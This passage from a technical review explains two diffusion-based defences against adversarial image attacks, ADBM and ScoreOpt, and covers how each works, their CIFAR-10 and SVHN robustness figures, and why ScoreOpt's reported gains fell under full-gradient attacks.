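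σ(t)² / σ(t*)².

With t* = 100 steps, 57% of the perturbation remains at step 75, 26% at step 50 and 8% at step 25.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a picture. ADBM learns to predict

noise + [σ(t)/σ(t*)²] · a,

so it treats the perturbation as part of the noise to remove. Everything else about purification stays the same, including the sampler. Since the new target differs only slightly from the old one, the team could fine-tune an existing model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training.

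*ADBM* argues that training a network to turn attacked pictures into clean ones without adding noise would fail because the two kinds of picture are so similar. A network that returned its input unchanged would already have a tiny training error, so training would do little to make it remove the attack.

The team generates the training attacks with a frozen classifier. For each image, they draw a timestep and a noise sample, then run three PGD steps to find a perturbation within 8/255 that makes the classifier mislabel the denoised result. They keep the timestep and noise fixed during these steps, so the attack doesn't need to average over draws. Leaving out the classifier, redrawing the timestep, or redrawing the noise each lowered ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 47.7% to about 44%, close to DiffPure's 42.2%.

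The team also drew t* at random between 100 and 200 steps during training. The network receives the current step but not t*, and the right correction depends on both. At step 100, the whole perturbation is present if t* is 100, but only 22% of it is present if t* is 200. The network therefore has to learn a compromise, which may remove too little of the perturbation when t* is 100, the value used for CIFAR-10.

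At equal t*, ADBM gained 5.5 points of robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 and lost about half a point of standard accuracy. The same paper also varied the timestep for DiffPure, which gives a scale for judging that gain.

| Defence | Steps of 1,000 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 92.5 | 42.2 |
| ADBM | 100 | 91.9 | 47.7 |
| DiffPure | 130 | 89.8 | 47.9 |

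Fine-tuning improved robustness about as much as 30 extra steps of noise, and it lost 2 points less accuracy on clean pictures. The improvement in the trade-off is modest but well supported, since both defences faced the same full-gradient attack. The advantage depends somewhat on the number of denoising steps. With one step instead of five, ADBM had 45.7% and DiffPure 43.0%.

The main theorem bounds the average squared distance between the purified and clean pictures in that one-step case by σ(t*)² · t* · δ, where t* is counted in steps and δ is the training loss. At 100 steps, δ is multiplied by about 12. A loss of zero would mean perfect recovery, and the team contrasts this with DiffPure's bound, which can never fall below the size of the attack. But noise destroys information about the picture that no denoiser can recover, so the loss cannot reach zero at any useful t*, and the theorem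 doesn't remove the drawback of a larger timestep.

ADBM gives up some of the independence from particular attacks that makes purification attractive, because it is trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 found with PGD against one classifier. This limits ADBM less than it limits adversarial training, since ADBM also improved on DiffPure against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks reported earlier. An ADBM model trained with a WideResNet-70-16 also protected a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer about as well as models trained for those classifiers. But adversarial training still does far better against a known ℓ∞ attack.

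Attackers who cannot see the purifier have little success against either version. On SVHN, *ADBM* reports an average accuracy of 93.2% under three query-based attacks and one attack transferred from the bare classifier, compared with 92.2% for DiffPure and 81.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Fine-tuning is therefore mainly useful to a defender who expects the attacker to have the weights.

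### Scores at many noise levels

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing t* and denoising step by step. Their defence, ScoreOpt, treats purification as a search for a plausible picture near the input. It repeatedly adjusts the picture x to reduce

‖D(x + σ · noise) − x‖²,

where D removes the noise in one step. A natural picture comes back from noising and denoising nearly unchanged, so this error is small. A perturbed picture comes back different, and the adjustment moves it towards what the denoiser returned. Each adjustment draws a new σ at random from a chosen range.

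The search needs some link to the input. Without one, both standard and robust accuracy fell sharply after enough adjustments, because the picture kept moving towards a typical image and lost its own content. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance from the input, standard accuracy stayed high but robust accuracy dropped a lot, the same effect that Lee and Kim found with GDMP.

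Their solution was to penalise the distance between denoised versions of the current picture and the input. The denoised input contains less of the perturbation, so the penalty brings less of it back into the picture. The reduction depends on σ. Along a direction with data variance 0.01, one-step denoising leaves 8% of a perturbation at σ = 0.34 but 50% at σ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues centre the range of σ on low values to preserve detail, which weakens this protection.

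With ScoreOpt, the defender still has to choose the lowest and highest noise levels σ, as well as the number and size of the adjustments. The method saves time, because about five adjustments are enough and each takes about twice as long as a denoising step.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported 95.18% standard accuracy and 71.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16, using the ℓ∞ attack under PGD+EOT. DiffPure's robust accuracy in the same table was 57.03%. They also reported 93.36% against StAdv, the attack against which DiffPure had performed worst.

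For these tests they approximated the attacker's gradients by differentiating through a single denoising step instead of the whole optimisation. They checked the approximation against exact gradients and found that the attack succeeded on 261 of 512 pictures either way. But they ran the check on a version of ScoreOpt with one adjustment, where the approximation leaves out very little. The check doesn't show whether the approximation works for a defence that makes several adjustments in a row.

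*ADBM* later tested ScoreOpt against attacks that used full gradients. ScoreOpt's robust accuracy was 13.28% against the ℓ∞ attack, 10.94% against ℓ1 attacks and 28.91% against ℓ2 attacks of size 1. DiffPure did far better in all three tests. The fall from 71.48% to 13.28% suggests that ScoreOpt's repeated adjustments had mostly made the attack harder to compute, while its low noise levels left much of the perturbation in place.
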